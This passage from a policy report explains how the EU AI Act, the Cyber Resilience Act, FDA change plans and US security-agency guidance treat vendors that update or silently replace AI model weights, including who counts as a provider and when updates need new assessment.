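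According to HumanXAI (2026), a blog on AI policy, systems already on the market before the deadlines must comply with the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them. The Act's original wording is "significant changes in their designs", and it is unclear whether new weights for the same architecture would count. A vendor could try to sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and argue that every later model file is only an update.

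### When a business becomes a provider of a general-purpose model

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. These duties include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. An office does not become the provider of such a model by downloading it and installing it unchanged.

A business that modifies the model can become a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which CERRE cites. The guidelines set a rough threshold for this: the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, further training of the same kind would reach this threshold at about five trillion. A law firm that fine-tunes the model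 on ten million tokens of its own contracts would use about 1/500,000 of that. If a business did cross the threshold, its duties would cover only its modification. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

Quantising the model or adding a small adapter therefore leaves most offices well below the limit. They can still become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. A company that builds a tool on a general-purpose model to filter job applicants becomes responsible because it has given the model a new purpose. CERRE finds the position less clear when personnel staff merely use a general assistant to summarise applications.

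### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026. The Act does not cover medical devices regulated under the EU's device rules. It also largely exempts free software that nobody sells, so a volunteer who shares GGUF files is unlikely to have duties under it.

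A model built into a browser or an appliance is part of the product. The manufacturer has to protect programs, data and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and distribute updates securely. Where appropriate, security updates should install automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out easily and to postpone them. The manufacturer also has to tell users about security updates and what they may need to do.

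Another requirement, that manufacturers deliver security fixes separately from new features "where technically feasible", is hard to apply to models. A programmer can often correct a few lines of ordinary code without changing anything else. But fixing a model's weakness to prompt injection may mean replacing all its weights, which can also change how it summarises contracts. A manufacturer could reasonably say that it can't separate the security fix from the other changes.

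The Act has its own definition of substantial modification, which CERRE describes as structured like the AI Act's but concerned with cybersecurity. Draft Commission guidance looks at whether an update introduces new ways to attack the product or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. A new model that leaves out more notice periods would not normally meet this test. An office that replaces a file for its own use also does not become a manufacturer, because this Act applies only to someone who modifies a product and then supplies it to others.

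### What the security agencies advise

The advice closest to a local installation is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from five countries issued in April 2024. It is for organisations that run AI developed by someone else on their own premises or in a private cloud. The agencies recommend that these organisations:

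- Check the origin and integrity of model files with signatures and checksums.
- Store a hash and an encrypted copy of every release where nobody can tamper with them.
- Keep models, settings and tests under version control, with limits on who can change them.
- Inspect a downloaded model in a separate environment before using it.
- Run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before switching to a new version, and prepare a way to roll back.

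*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and others including the NSA, advises publishers to release hashes or signatures of the weights as soon as training ends. It also advises them to treat major updates as new versions and to help users evaluate a changed model, for instance by offering a preview. Chrome replaces its model while hiding the version from web pages, which is hard to reconcile with the last recommendation. *AI Data Security*, which the NSA, CISA and partners published in May 2025, concentrates on training and operating data. It recommends signing each revision, with signatures that can withstand quantum computers.

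All of this is advice, so a private office that doesn't follow it breaks no law unless a contract or its sector's rules make it compulsory.

### The four texts compared

| | Record of versions | Proof of integrity | Test of behaviour | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules and change plans | Required | Covered by separate cybersecurity rules | Required by the authorised plan | Recommended, and the FDA can require it |
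| AI Act, high-risk systems | Required in the technical documentation | Protection against tampering required, but no particular method | Required for the first assessment and after a substantial modification | Instructions must describe planned changes, but not announce each update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Required, including a list of software components | Required, but no particular method | Security only | Required for security updates |
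| NSA, CISA and partners | Recommended | Hashes and signatures recommended | Recommended before each new version | Publishers should help users evaluate changes |

None of the three sets of binding rules requires a manufacturer to publish the SHA-256 digest of a model file. A manufacturer could comply using another method, which might still leave an administrator unable to identify the exact weights.

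### When a silent change breaks a rule

The clearest breach would be for a manufacturer to install significantly different weights in a medical device outside its authorised plan, even if the new model were better. A manufacturer that runs the plan's tests but fails to send a notice it promised in the plan has also departed from the plan.

After December 2027, a vendor would breach the AI Act if it replaced the model in a hiring system, made an unforeseen change that affected compliance, and carried on without a new assessment. If the vendor had foreseen the change and results stayed within the limits it had set, it would not be in breach, even though employers might notice different rankings. The vendor would still have to monitor how the system performed.

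A new model that omits notice periods from the contract office's summaries breaches none of these rules. Summarising commercial contracts is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the model is not a medical device. The firm may still be liable to a client for a missed deadline, but that liability comes from its contract or professional duties and would be the same if an employee had misread the page. The complaint that Chrome's download broke European privacy law does not cover this case either, because it concerns storing the file without consent, not the quality of the answers.

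### Approval for every update

Requiring approval for every new model would catch some harmful changes, but it would also delay fixes for known faults. The FDA aims to complete its most common type of device review in 90 days, not counting the time a manufacturer takes to answer questions. A medical product that changed its language model eight times a year, as Mender's voice assistant does, would need 720 days of review for each year's updates if the reviews ran one after another. Its manufacturer would probably release fewer updates and let small faults accumulate.

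A CERRE paper makes a similar argument about the AI Act. If regulators treat too many updates as substantial, companies may avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the think tank's series, and all three would benefit from a lenient reading, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The paper also acknowledges that many small updates could add up to a large change that nobody assesses, and suggests reviewing their combined effect periodically.

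Plans agreed in advance address much of the objection about delay, because the regulator examines the tests once and the manufacturer can then install each update as soon as it passes them. This works best for foreseeable faults, such as too many false alarms. It helps less with a newly discovered weakness or a switch to another company's model, because the agreed tests may be the wrong ones.

The FDA's discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy paid to help companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this because a study before release covers only one version of the model. It does not address the drawback that monitoring detects a failure only after the device has been used on patients.
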